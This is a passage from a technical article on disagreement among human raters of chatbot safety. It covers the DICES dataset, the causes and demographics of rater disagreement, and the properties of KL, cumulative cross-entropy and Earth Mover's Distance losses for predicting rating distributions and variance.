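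Guidelines never cover everything, though. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that raters have to fill the gaps with personal judgment. The policy's author may not have an answer for these cases either.

DICES raters answered questions about both opinion and fact. In the larger part of the dataset, the overall question, as *SimBench* reproduces it, asks for a personal view: whether raters "perceive" the response to be unsafe for any reason. But DICES raters also had to say whether a conversation contains demonstrably false theories, and if two raters disagree about that, one of them is probably mistaken. In the smaller part, a single "yes" makes the overall verdict "unsafe", so the distribution of verdicts combines disagreements about values with disagreements about facts.

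Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, examined how these disagreements arise. They distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy:

- **Operational failure**: raters misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, so the developer should improve training and quality control.
- **Policy ambiguity**: the wording allows several readings, so the developer should clarify it.
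- **Value pluralism**: raters hold different views about what is harmful, so the developer has to decide how to take these views into account.

Only value pluralism, where raters disagree because they hold different values, clearly justifies keeping the full distribution of ratings. The boundary between pluralism and an ambiguous policy is blurry, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a policy often means choosing one set of values over another. Raters who compare two chatbot responses can disagree for similar reasons.

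The team built a simple model of each rater's behaviour to find the causes without asking raters for explanations. A language model first identifies which concepts are present in a conversation, such as a false claim or a chatbot that changes the subject. An algorithm then looks for combinations of concepts that predict when the rater will answer "unsafe". This produces a short list of rules, which the team compared with the rules that best fit the safety expert's labels.

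On the smaller part of DICES, some raters' rules marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot's response was harmless. The instructions were to judge only the last response, so Oesterling and colleagues classify this as an operational failure. Other raters objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark instead of challenging it, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The expert considered such responses safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these differences to policy ambiguity, because the instructions did not specify whether deflecting a remark is good enough.

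The team notes that the method shows what a rater responds to but not why. A rater who objects whenever the user is abusive may have misread the instructions or believe that a chatbot should not chat pleasantly with such a user. The team also says its data cover all 123 raters, so they may include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. If so, operational failures would look more common than they are in the cleaned dataset.

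The same study had five language models label chatbot responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances from another safety dataset, BeaverTails. Any two models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of items. Oesterling and colleagues argue that people would probably disagree more, since earlier research found less disagreement among language models than among humans. Extrapolating from the models' disagreement, they estimate that relabelling BeaverTails with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels.

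### Whose opinions the distribution describes

If raters answer carefully and the task asks for their opinions, the label distribution is a small opinion survey, with the weaknesses of one. Röttger and colleagues point out that a developer must first decide whose opinions to survey. Some researchers have asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them, and others have recruited feminist activists to label hate speech. A representative survey could require dozens or hundreds of raters for each item. One study of toxicity used 641 raters, but for only 15 texts.

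Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters for the smaller part of DICES in roughly equal numbers from four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups, so that they could compare the groups. After the quality checks, 25 of the 104 raters were white and 49 belonged to Generation Z, the youngest age group. With this mix of raters, the pooled distribution doesn't estimate what the American public thinks. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another would call a response unsafe. The pooled figure is 40% if the groups are the same size, but 28% if the second group is four times as large.

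Rater groups in DICES differ in how much their members agree, but the pattern depends on the measure. On a standard measure of reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. When agreement is measured as the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, white raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least.

Oesterling and colleagues found that demographic groups objected to different responses. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Most millennials considered the response unsafe, but older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough, which college-educated raters considered unsafe and raters with a high school education or less considered safe. For most demographic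 groups, they also found rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

Despite these differences between groups, demographics are a poor predictor of individual ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues gave their model each rater's age, gender, race and education. For raters outside the training data, this information improved predictions very little compared with the text alone. It did help for raters in the training data, but mostly for those whose combination of characteristics was unique, so the combination served as an ID number. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics helped more than ID numbers did. In any case, a pool can be balanced on all four characteristics and still leave out a point of view that none of them captures.

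### Keeping a record of who gave which rating

A pooled distribution hides differences between groups of raters even if the pool is representative. If 40% of raters call a response unsafe, that could be 40% of every group, or 80% of one half and nobody in the other. An operator whose users mostly resemble the first half would want to know which. Several methods preserve this information by modelling raters or groups separately.

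Davani and colleagues (2022) train a model that processes the text once and then has a separate output for each rater. The operator can combine the predictions into a majority vote or a distribution, and can also see which raters are likely to object. Orlikowski and colleagues use rater ID numbers for a similar purpose and found that the IDs helped most where opinions differed. On texts with above-average disagreement, combining the individual predictions gave a distribution closer to the real one than the distribution from a model given only the text.

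*Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, also predicts the ratings of individual people, but lets the operator choose whose ratings count. For a comment about a religious minority, the operator might ask for a jury in which half the members belong to that minority. The system predicts how raters with the requested characteristics would judge the comment and combines the predictions into a verdict. This makes the choice of population explicit, and the operator can change it without collecting new ratings. But the system can only draw on people in the dataset, and it needs personal details about them, such as their race, religion and political affiliation.

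Modelling every rater is difficult if there are many of them or if some have rated very little. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give the example of an emotion dataset in which one person labelled 3 texts and another labelled 4,800. They propose to group raters by how they vote, which requires only anonymous ID numbers:

1. For each pair of raters, measure how well they agree on the items that both have labelled.
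2. Use a clustering algorithm to put raters who agree with each other in the same group. The number of groups is usually the smallest number of raters that any item has, often three.
3. Take a majority vote within each group, and train a model to predict every group's label.

In a dataset of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, this reduced 11 raters to three groups. Belay and colleagues worked with 40 datasets in 18 languages, but in most, the same few people had labelled everything, so there was nothing to cluster. They compared grouped and individual raters on the other 15. When each group or rater had a separate model, grouping gave better results on 11 of the 15 datasets.

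Belay and colleagues also report large gains over models trained on majority votes, but some of those models had barely learned anything. On sentiment data in Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-vote model scored 26.5 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, and the best clustered model scored 66.3. About 66% of the texts are neutral, so a model that always predicted "neutral" would also score 26.5. The test is also a poor measure of whether clustering preserves minority views, because it combines the groups' predictions by majority vote and compares the result with majority labels.

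All these methods need records of which ratings came from the same person, and jury learning and NUTMEG's demographic groups also need personal details about the raters. Many published datasets contain neither. Collecting this information creates a privacy risk, which Ivey and colleagues consider worth taking if developers store the data responsibly. Removing names may not be enough to protect raters, since Orlikowski and colleagues' model could recognise some of them by their age, gender, race and education alone.

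## Loss functions for ordinal distributions: KL divergence, cumulative cross-entropy and Earth Mover's Distance

Soft-label cross-entropy, the usual loss function for training on label distributions, treats the levels of a scale as unordered categories. Cumulative cross-entropy and Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) take the order into account, so they penalize probability on a wrong level more the further away that level is. But EMD has two versions, and the simpler one can train a model towards the wrong distribution when each item has only a few ratings.

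### The formulas

As before, pₖ is the share of raters who chose level k, and qₖ is the model's prediction of it. The cumulative share Pₖ is the share of raters who chose level k or lower, and Qₖ is the model's prediction of that. For the target [0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0], the cumulative shares are 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. The last one is always 1, so a five-level scale has four that can vary, one for each boundary between neighbouring levels.

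The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the two distributions level by level:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

KL divergence is the soft-label cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value for the same target. The model can't change that value, so training with either loss has the same effect. A level that no rater chose adds nothing to the loss directly, so probability that the model puts there raises the loss only by leaving less for the levels that raters did choose.

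*Cumulative cross-entropy* replaces the scale with a series of yes-or-no questions. On a scale from 0 to 4, these are whether the rating is above 0, above 1, above 2 and above 3. A single rating of 2 answers them yes, yes, no, no. The five ratings in the worked example answer them with shares of 80%, 20%, 0% and 0% "yes". The loss is the sum of the four binary cross-entropies:

L = −Σₖ [(1 − Pₖ) ln(1 − Qₖ) + Pₖ ln Qₖ]

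Its lowest value is above zero whenever raters disagree, so it is easier to compare predictions by their excess over that value.

Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016), in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, define *EMD* as the minimum cost of moving the mass of one distribution until it matches another. The cost of each move is the amount of mass times the distance it travels. For unordered categories, finding the cheapest set of moves can take some computation. On a scale with equally spaced levels, there is a simple formula:

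EMD = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

The formula works because any surplus at or below level k has to cross the boundary between k and k + 1. The gap between the cumulative shares at k is therefore the amount of mass that crosses that boundary.

Hou and colleagues train with a version that squares each gap:

Squared EMD = Σₖ (Pₖ − Qₖ)²

The squared EMD is not the square of the EMD, because the differences are squared before they are summed. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) call it the Cramér distance in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, and statisticians who evaluate forecasts call it the integrated quadratic distance. The version without squares, also known as the Wasserstein distance, is called "absolute EMD" below where the difference matters.

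### One target and three predictions

The table compares three predictions for the comment in the worked example, whose target is [0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0].

| Prediction | KL | Excess cumulative cross-entropy | Absolute EMD | Squared EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: [0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0] | 0.109 | 0.131 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| B: [0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0.1] | 0.109 | 0.236 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |
| C: [0.05, 0.75, 0.2, 0, 0] | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |

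A puts a tenth of the probability on level 3 and B puts a tenth on level 4, "extremely toxic", but no rater chose either level. KL is the same for both because they agree on all the levels that raters chose. Only level 1 contributes, with 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.109.

The other three losses are higher for B. Turning A into the target means moving 0.1 of the mass from level 3 to level 1, a distance of two steps, so the EMD is 0.2. In B the same mass has to move three steps, so the EMD is 0.3. For cumulative cross-entropy, A gives the wrong probability for two of the four questions. It puts 30% of ratings above 1, when the true share is 20%, which adds 0.026 to the loss. It also puts 10% above 2, when the true share is zero, which adds 0.105. B has both of these errors and also puts 10% above 3, which adds another 0.105.

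C puts no probability on the wrong end of the scale, but it gives level 0 only 5%, although 20% of raters chose it. C has the highest KL loss of the three, but it does better than B on the other losses because its misplaced probability is only one step from where it belongs. Training with KL would therefore favor a model that sometimes predicts "extremely toxic" for no reason over one that confuses "not toxic" with the next level up.

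The two versions of EMD rank A and C differently. C has one gap of 0.15 between the cumulative shares and A has two gaps of 0.1, so C has the lower sum but A has the lower sum of squares. Squaring gives large gaps more weight relative to small ones.

### Proper scoring rules

A good training loss should be lowest when the model predicts the true distribution. Forecasters have studied this requirement for decades, since they too predict probabilities and then observe a single outcome. A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) treats scores as rewards, but the same definitions work for losses. A loss is *proper* if a forecaster can't lower her expected loss by reporting a distribution other than the one she believes, and *strictly proper* if any other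 report raises it. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the use of such rules for assessing forecasts to meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s.

Some rules that look reasonable fail this test. The linear score, for instance, gives a model a reward equal to the share it predicted for the level that a random rater chooses. In the worked example, a model that predicts the true distribution earns 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.44 on average. A model that puts everything on level 1 earns 0.6, so this rule would train the model to ignore the two raters who chose other levels. Gneiting and Raftery note that the linear score isn't proper, despite its intuitive appeal.

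The logarithmic score, −ln qₖ for a rating of k, is strictly proper. Its average over the raters is the soft-label cross-entropy, so KL is lowest at the true distribution. Cumulative cross-entropy applies the logarithmic score to each yes-or-no question. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper rules is proper, and this sum is strictly proper because the probabilities of the answers to all four questions determine the whole distribution.

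Squared EMD corresponds to the *ranked probability score*, which asks the same questions but uses squared error instead of logarithms. For a single rating y, it is

RPS = Σₖ (Qₖ − 1{y ≤ k})²

where 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if the rating is at or below level k and 0 otherwise. Prediction A has the cumulative shares 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. If the rater chose level 1, the correct values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the score is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.14. Ratings of 0 and 2 give 0.74 and 0.54. The average over the five raters is 0.34, and a prediction equal to the target would average 0.32. The difference of 0.02 is exactly the squared EMD of A. In general,

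average RPS = Σₖ (Pₖ − Qₖ)² + Σₖ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)

The second sum depends only on how much the raters disagree, so the model can lower its average score only by reducing the squared EMD.

KL, cumulative cross-entropy and squared EMD therefore have the same best prediction. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to predict every distribution exactly, all three would produce the same model. Real models make errors, so the choice of loss matters, because the three losses rank imperfect predictions such as A, B and C differently.

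Statisticians disagree about whether a scoring rule should take distance into account. In 1979 Bernardo argued that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. He proved that, under some technical conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule of this kind. Gneiting and Raftery think his premise is debatable, and mention atmospheric scientists who prefer rules that give some credit for being close. There is a similar case for giving such credit in safety ratings, because if raters call a comment mildly toxic, predicting "not toxic" is usually a less serious mistake than predicting "extremely toxic".

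Bellemare and colleagues compared the losses on an ordinal task, predicting the year in which a song was written, from 1922 to 2011, from 90 audio features. The model output a probability for each year. Training with squared EMD gave the lowest error, measured in years, but slightly worse log-likelihood than training with KL, which optimises log-likelihood directly. Absolute EMD did significantly worse. The result may not carry over to a toxicity scale, which has 5 levels instead of 90 and so leaves much less room for large errors. Zhang and Çöltekin compared such losses on human ratings and found smaller differences.

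### Training with one rating per item

Because the three losses are proper, a developer can train a model to predict rating distributions with only one rating per comment. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comments that look alike to the model, and for each of them 20% of the rater population would choose 0, 60% would choose 1 and 20% would choose 2. If the developer asks one randomly chosen person to rate each comment, about 200 of the ratings will be 0, 600 will be 1 and 200 will be 2. The average loss over these ratings is lowest when the model predicts roughly [0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0] for every comment.

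Each item in this dataset has a single randomly chosen rating as its label, so minority answers still appear in the right proportion across the dataset. The model therefore learns the distribution even though every training target is a hard label. This means that the overconfidence majority labels cause comes from the voting, not from having only one label per item.

Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, call a measure of distance between distributions *k-proper* if, when it compares predictions with random samples of k observations, its expected value is lowest for the true distribution. They prove that any distance derived from a proper scoring rule is k-proper for every k. The theorem applies to KL, squared EMD and the excess cumulative cross-entropy. Bellemare and colleagues express the same idea in terms of training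 steps. For KL and squared EMD, the average adjustment a model receives from small samples equals the adjustment it would receive from the full population.

The result holds only on average. Single ratings are noisy, so the model needs enough similar items for the noise to cancel out. Each rating must also be a random draw, because if only the most easily offended people answer, the model learns their distribution. A large model that memorises its training data would reproduce each comment's single rating, whichever loss the developer chose. The developer also can't check the prediction for a single comment against one rating.

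### Why absolute EMD needs many raters

Absolute EMD is not k-proper. The derivation below shows why, assuming that raters are drawn independently at random from a large population, that the model receives many comments it can't distinguish, and that it can predict any share.

Absolute Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) can train a model to ignore a minority of raters when each comment has few ratings. Suppose that one person in ten would rate each comment in a set above a given threshold on the scale. If five people rate each comment, the probability that none of them goes above the threshold is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the observed share is 0 for most comments and at least 20% for the rest. At this threshold, absolute EMD measures the absolute difference between the predicted and observed shares. A model that predicts the true share of 10% has an average loss of 0.118, while a model that predicts 0 has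 an average loss of 0.100, so training pushes the prediction to 0.

Absolute error favours the median of the observed shares, while squared error favours their mean. With five raters per item and a true share of 10%, the mean is 10% but the median is 0. The median can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so absolute EMD trains the model to round every share to one of these values.

| True share above the threshold | Share that minimises absolute EMD |
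|---|---|
| below 13% | 0% |
| 13 to 31% | 20% |
| 31 to 50% | 40% |
| 50 to 69% | 60% |
| 69 to 87% | 80% |
| above 87% | 100% |

The same happens at every threshold. The medians are always in the right order, so together they form a valid distribution, and this distribution minimises absolute EMD over the whole scale.

Rounding sometimes gives the right answer. In the worked example, 80% of ratings are above 0 and 20% are above 1. If these are also the shares in the population, five raters per comment would leave both unchanged. With three raters per comment, the number that HelpSteer2 kept, every share below 21% becomes 0, so the best prediction is [0, 1, 0, 0, 0], the same as a majority label. With a single rating, absolute EMD always favours putting all the probability on the median level. In this example, that prediction has an average loss of 0.40, compared with 0.64 for the true distribution.

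Bellemare and colleagues give the mirror image of this case. With five samples and a true share of 90%, the loss is lowest at a predicted share of 100%. They also prove that no fixed number of samples removes the problem for every distribution, so however many raters a developer asks, the loss can still be lowest at 0% for a small enough minority. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found a similar bias for forecasts of continuous quantities. In their simulations, a forecast with too little spread scored better than the true distribution for samples of up to 25 observations.

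The bias shrinks as the number of raters grows. With 25 raters per item, only shares below about 2.7% round to 0, and with the 104 raters in the smaller part of DICES, the limit is about 0.7%. But most safety datasets have three to five raters per item, and an operator may want to predict even a small share of votes for the most severe level. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an operator should block a text when 10% of raters would call it severe. A model trained with absolute EMD on five ratings would predict 0% for a text that 12% of raters would call severe.

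Squaring the gaps avoids these problems without extra computation. Bellemare and colleagues show that, among distances that raise the gaps between cumulative shares to some power, only the squared version gives the right adjustment on average. Papers that report results with "EMD" should therefore specify whether the gaps are squared. Zhang and Çöltekin's description, for example, fits both versions.

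### The direction of KL

KL is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. The version above, KL(p‖q), has the target first and is called *forward KL*. *Reverse KL* has the prediction first:

KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

In the Microsoft paper *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue for training on soft labels and say that only forward KL is consistent with that aim. They claim that for the target (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL is lowest at (1, 0, 0), the majority label.

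If the model can output any distribution, forward and reverse KL both have their only minimum at the target. Neither can be negative. For a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL is zero when the model predicts the target and ln(1 / 0.6), or about 0.51, when it predicts (1, 0, 0).

Forward and reverse KL have the same minimum when the model can match the target distribution, but their minima can differ when it can't. Suppose a comment divides raters sharply, with the distribution [0.48, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.48], and the model can output only single-peaked distributions, specifically those for the number of heads in four tosses of a coin with any bias. Forward KL is then lowest for a fair coin, which gives [0.06, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25, 0.06]. This prediction gives some probability to both camps' ratings, but its most likely rating is one that only 2% of raters chose. Reverse KL is lowest for an extremely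 biased coin, which gives about [0.98, 0.02, 0, 0, 0] or its mirror image, so the prediction describes one camp well and leaves out the other. Researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because of this behaviour.

A softmax output over five levels has no such restriction on its shape, so mode-seeking is a weak reason to avoid reverse KL in a rating classifier. A better reason is that reverse KL is infinite if the model gives any probability to a level that no rater chose, and with five raters per item, most targets contain such levels. Suppose five people rate one comment 0, and five others rate a very similar comment 4. No single prediction has a finite reverse KL for both. A developer could prevent this by adding a small amount to every share in the targets, but the result would then depend on the amount. Forward KL also has the advantage of being k-proper, so Singh and colleagues were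 right to use it even though their argument fails.

The order of the arguments is easy to get wrong in code because notation varies. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print the formula with the prediction first, although their proof applies to the version with the target first. Gneiting and Raftery correctly put the target first.

### Threshold outputs that contradict each other

Cumulative cross-entropy needs a predicted answer to each of the four questions. Many ordinal models have a separate output for each question, and these outputs can contradict each other. If a model predicts that 30% of ratings are above 2 and 40% are above 3, the predicted share of ratings at level 3 is −10%. Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019), in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, describe the same problem in models that estimate age from photographs, where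 one output may indicate that a person is over 30 and another that the same person is under 20.

Their remedy, called CORAL, makes the outputs share everything except a constant. The network computes one number g for each item, and the prediction for each threshold is

P(rating > k) = σ(g + bₖ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constants bₖ are the same for all items, and Cao and colleagues prove that these constants are in decreasing order when the loss is at its minimum. If two were out of order, setting one equal to the other would lower the loss. The proof assumes one label per item, but it extends to label distributions because a developer can enter each item once for every rating.

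CORAL is a poor choice for predicting disagreement, though. The single number g determines the whole predicted distribution, and raising g raises the predicted average, so two items with the same predicted average must have the same predicted distribution. A comment that everyone rated 2 and a comment rated 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4 both average 2. If CORAL predicts both averages correctly, it must predict the same amount of disagreement for both comments. Cao and colleagues tested the method on photographs with one recorded age each, where this limitation matters less.

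*Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) also warns that sharing weights may limit what CORAL can learn, and describes a successor, CORN, that removes the constraint. Each CORN output predicts a conditional probability, the chance that a rating is above level k given that it is above k − 1. In the worked example:

1. The first output learns from all five ratings. Four of them are above 0, so its target is 0.8.
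2. The second output learns only from those four. One of them is above 1, so its target is 0.25.
3. The third output learns only from the one rating above 1. That rating is not above 2, so its target is 0.

Multiplying the outputs gives the shares above each threshold, which are 0.8, then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, then 0. Each step multiplies by a number between 0 and 1, so the shares can never increase. CORN can represent any distribution on the scale, but its later outputs are trained on fewer ratings. In a dataset where most comments are harmless, the output for the most severe level may be trained on very few.

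A developer can also avoid the problem without either method by using an ordinary softmax output and adding up the shares of all levels above k to get the prediction for each threshold. These sums are always in the right order. The same output works with KL, cumulative cross-entropy and both versions of EMD, so these losses are easy to compare.

### Zeros, gradients and the spacing of levels

Forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a level that some rater chose. Softmax never outputs an exact zero in theory, but very small probabilities can round to zero, so software normally computes their logarithms directly. The loss still has no upper limit. If the model gives level 4 a probability of 0.001, a single rating of 4 produces a loss of 6.9. Squared EMD for one rating on a five-level scale is at most 4. A few careless ratings can therefore disturb training more under KL,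 although neither loss filters them out.

The low ceiling of squared EMD has a drawback when a model is confidently wrong. Training adjusts the raw scores according to the *gradient*, which measures how much the loss changes when a score changes. For cross-entropy with softmax, the gradient for each level is simply qₖ − pₖ, the predicted share minus the target share. Suppose all raters chose 0, but the model gives level 4 a probability of 0.996 and each other level 0.001. The gradient for the raw score of level 0 then has these sizes:

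- cross-entropy: 1.0
- cumulative cross-entropy: 2.1
- squared EMD: 0.008

With squared EMD, the model would initially correct this mistake over a hundred times more slowly than with cross-entropy. Cumulative cross-entropy takes order into account without this weakness.

Absolute EMD can also be hard to train with. When Hou and colleagues used it directly with single labels, the model predicted roughly equal probabilities for all classes, so they instead added a distance-based penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that the Wasserstein distance's bias with small samples is one reason two other teams had to combine it with KL to get good results.

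Both versions of EMD, as given above, treat all neighbouring levels as equally far apart. Zhang and Çöltekin make this assumption for their toxicity, hate-speech and offensive-language ratings. An ordinal scale doesn't guarantee it, since raters may see a much bigger difference between "very toxic" and "extremely toxic" than between the two lowest levels. Cumulative cross-entropy makes much the same assumption by weighting the four questions equally, even though it assigns no distances to the levels.

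A developer with a better estimate of the distances between ratings can weight each term in the sum. If the step from 3 to 4 counts three times as much as the others, the absolute EMD of prediction A stays at 0.2, but that of B rises from 0.3 to 0.5. An operator who acts only on texts above a certain level could give that threshold the most weight. Squared EMD and cumulative cross-entropy remain strictly proper with any positive weights, so the true distribution still gives the lowest expected loss even if the guess about the spacing is wrong. The weights only affect how training trades off errors when the model can't avoid them all.

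## Predicting the variance directly or deriving it from a predicted distribution

Some uses of a model require only an estimate of how much raters will disagree. Zhang and Çöltekin, for example, suggest assigning more raters to items that will probably divide opinion and fewer to the rest. A developer can train a model to output the variance of an item's ratings directly, which is called *variance regression*, or train it to predict the whole distribution and then compute the variance from that.

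In Zhang and Çöltekin's experiment, the two approaches performed about equally, and neither did very well. They estimate slightly different quantities, because the variance of a predicted distribution also includes the model's uncertainty about what kind of item it has received.

### One experiment with six training objectives

Zhang and Çöltekin used offensive-language and hate-speech ratings on three-level scales and toxicity ratings on a five-level scale. A small pretrained sentence encoder turned each text into a list of numbers, and a neural network made its prediction from them. Half of the items served for training, a quarter for deciding when to stop and a quarter for testing. The team repeated everything with five random splits and kept the network the same, apart from what it learned to predict:

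- **Variance regression** predicts the variance of the item's ratings.
- **Four distribution models** predict the share of raters at each level. Their losses are EMD, EMD with a penalty on the mean, cumulative cross-entropy and KL divergence.
- **The binary baseline** predicts the share of raters who scored the item above the midpoint of the scale.

The baseline keeps the share of such raters, so it still distinguishes an item with three out of five from one with five out of five. None of the six models was trained on majority votes, so the experiment can't show how much training on distributions improves on training on majority votes.

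The target is the *unbiased variance*, which divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by N − 1, where N is the number of raters. For the ratings 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2, this gives 0.5, while dividing by N gives 0.4. Dividing by N underestimates the variance in the rater population when there are few raters.

For a distribution model, the predicted variance is

σ̂² = Σₖ qₖ(k − μ̂)², where μ̂ = Σₖ k qₖ

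The softmax output in the worked example, [0.204, 0.554, 0.204, 0.028, 0.010], has a mean of 1.09 and a variance of 0.60. Levels 3 and 4 together have less than 4% of the probability, but they contribute almost a third of the variance because they are far from the mean. Small errors in the predicted probabilities at the far end of the scale can therefore make an otherwise good variance estimate inaccurate.

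Zhang and Çöltekin proposed the mean penalty, which adds the squared error of the predicted mean to the EMD. They say the EMD does not directly constrain the mean, but absolute EMD does limit the error in the mean. That error equals Σₖ(Pₖ − Qₖ), and absolute EMD sums the absolute values of the same differences, so the error can't be larger than the EMD.

The penalty does distinguish between predictions with the same EMD. For the target [0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0], the predictions [0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0] and [0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0] both have an absolute EMD of 0.2. The first has a mean of 1.2 instead of 1.0, so a penalty with a weight of 1 adds 0.04 to its loss. The second has the right mean, so the penalty adds nothing. If Zhang and Çöltekin used absolute EMD, the penalty may also offset some of its bias with few raters, because squared error is lowest at the true mean.

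### What the results support

The table gives the squared error of the predicted variance (lower is better) and Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and observed variance (higher is better). The ± figures are standard deviations over the five splits.

| Objective | Offensive: error | Offensive: correlation | Hate speech: error | Hate speech: correlation | Toxicity: error | Toxicity: correlation |
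|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary baseline | 0.218 ± 0.003 | 0.344 | 0.275 ± 0.014 | 0.435 | 2.203 ± 0.021 | 0.290 |
| Variance regression | 0.195 ± 0.008 | 0.389 | 0.197 ± 0.003 | 0.424 | 1.005 ± 0.027 | 0.308 |
| EMD | 0.227 ± 0.008 | 0.393 | 0.216 ± 0.019 | 0.454 | 1.179 ± 0.060 | 0.307 |
| EMD with mean penalty | 0.206 ± 0.003 | 0.386 | 0.197 ± 0.011 | 0.445 | 1.087 ± 0.049 | 0.303 |
| Cumulative cross-entropy | 0.248 ± 0.006 | 0.371 | 0.204 ± 0.008 | 0.449 | 1.056 ± 0.028 | 0.306 |
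| KL divergence | 0.251 ± 0.014 | 0.372 | 0.206 ± 0.008 | 0.445 | 1.061 ± 0.012 | 0.298 |

Variance regression has the lowest error on offensive language and toxicity, and it ties with mean-penalized EMD on hate speech. It should do well on this measure, since it is the only model trained to predict the variance itself. On toxicity, its lead over cumulative cross-entropy is nearly twice the standard deviation across splits.

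Plain EMD has the highest correlation on offensive language and hate speech, and variance regression has the highest on toxicity. EMD leads variance regression by 0.004 on offensive language and by 0.030 on hate speech, the smallest dataset, and trails it by 0.001 on toxicity. The table gives no standard deviations for correlations, and the gaps are too small to give much support to Zhang and Çöltekin's suggestion that predicting a single statistic can make a model fit noise, while predicting the whole distribution lets it learn more structure.

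Two of the paper's claims also don't match its table. Zhang and Çöltekin report that EMD with the mean penalty consistently outperforms plain EMD and KL, but KL has the lower error on toxicity, 1.061 against 1.087. They also call KL the worst loss, particularly on the five-level scale, because it ignores the distance between ratings. KL does have the lowest correlation of the four distribution models on toxicity, by 0.005, but it ties with cumulative cross-entropy on offensive language and with mean-penalized EMD on hate speech. Plain EMD, which accounts for distance, has the highest error of the four on both hate speech and toxicity.

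A model can rank items well and still predict the wrong amount of variance. Doubling every prediction, for example, would change the model's error but not its rank correlation. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with yes-or-no labels, where the true shares of "yes" for two items are 0.33 and 0.40. Predictions of 0.40 and 0.33 are closer to the truth on average than predictions of 0.15 and 0.40, but they put the items in the wrong order. Developers need a good ranking to assign extra raters to the most contested 10% of items, and accurate values to set a fixed limit on acceptable variance.

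The baseline's results raise a further doubt. Its high error on toxicity probably comes mostly from the units, because a yes-or-no outcome coded as 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. Rank correlation doesn't depend on units, and the baseline's correlation on toxicity is only 0.018 below the best model's. On hate speech, the baseline has a higher correlation (0.435) than variance regression (0.424), even though it can't distinguish a rating of 0 from a rating of 1.

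Much of the models' correlation may come from predicting severity. Ratings can't vary much if their mean is near an end of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 2, the variance can be at most m(2 − m), where m is the mean. This limit is 0.19 when m is 0.1 and 1 when m is 1. A model that identifies obviously harmless texts will therefore identify many texts that raters agree on. Zhang and Çöltekin could test this by computing the correlation for m(2 − m) alone, using the predicted mean as m. If it matched the correlations in the table, the models would have learned little about disagreement beyond what severity implies.

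The paper also reports how well each model detects whether an item's raters disagreed at all. On toxicity, all six models have an F1 score of about 0.919, but a model that always predicted disagreement would have the same score, because about 85% of the items have some disagreement. F1 scores are lower on offensive language (0.59 to 0.61) and hate speech (0.72 to 0.74), and they differ little between models.

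### Predictions that stay near the middle

Zhang and Çöltekin also grouped the test items by their observed variance. The average predicted variance rose from each group to the next, but much less steeply than the observed variance. The models underestimated the variance of the most contested items and had trouble distinguishing moderate from high variance. They rarely predicted zero variance for items on which all raters agreed.

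Some of this compression is desirable, because with about four or five raters, an item can have an extreme observed variance by chance. A good model should predict something closer to the average for similar items. Grouping the items by *predicted* variance would be a fairer test. If items with a predicted variance of 0.8 have an average observed variance of 0.8, the predictions are accurate on average, even if they never reach the extremes.

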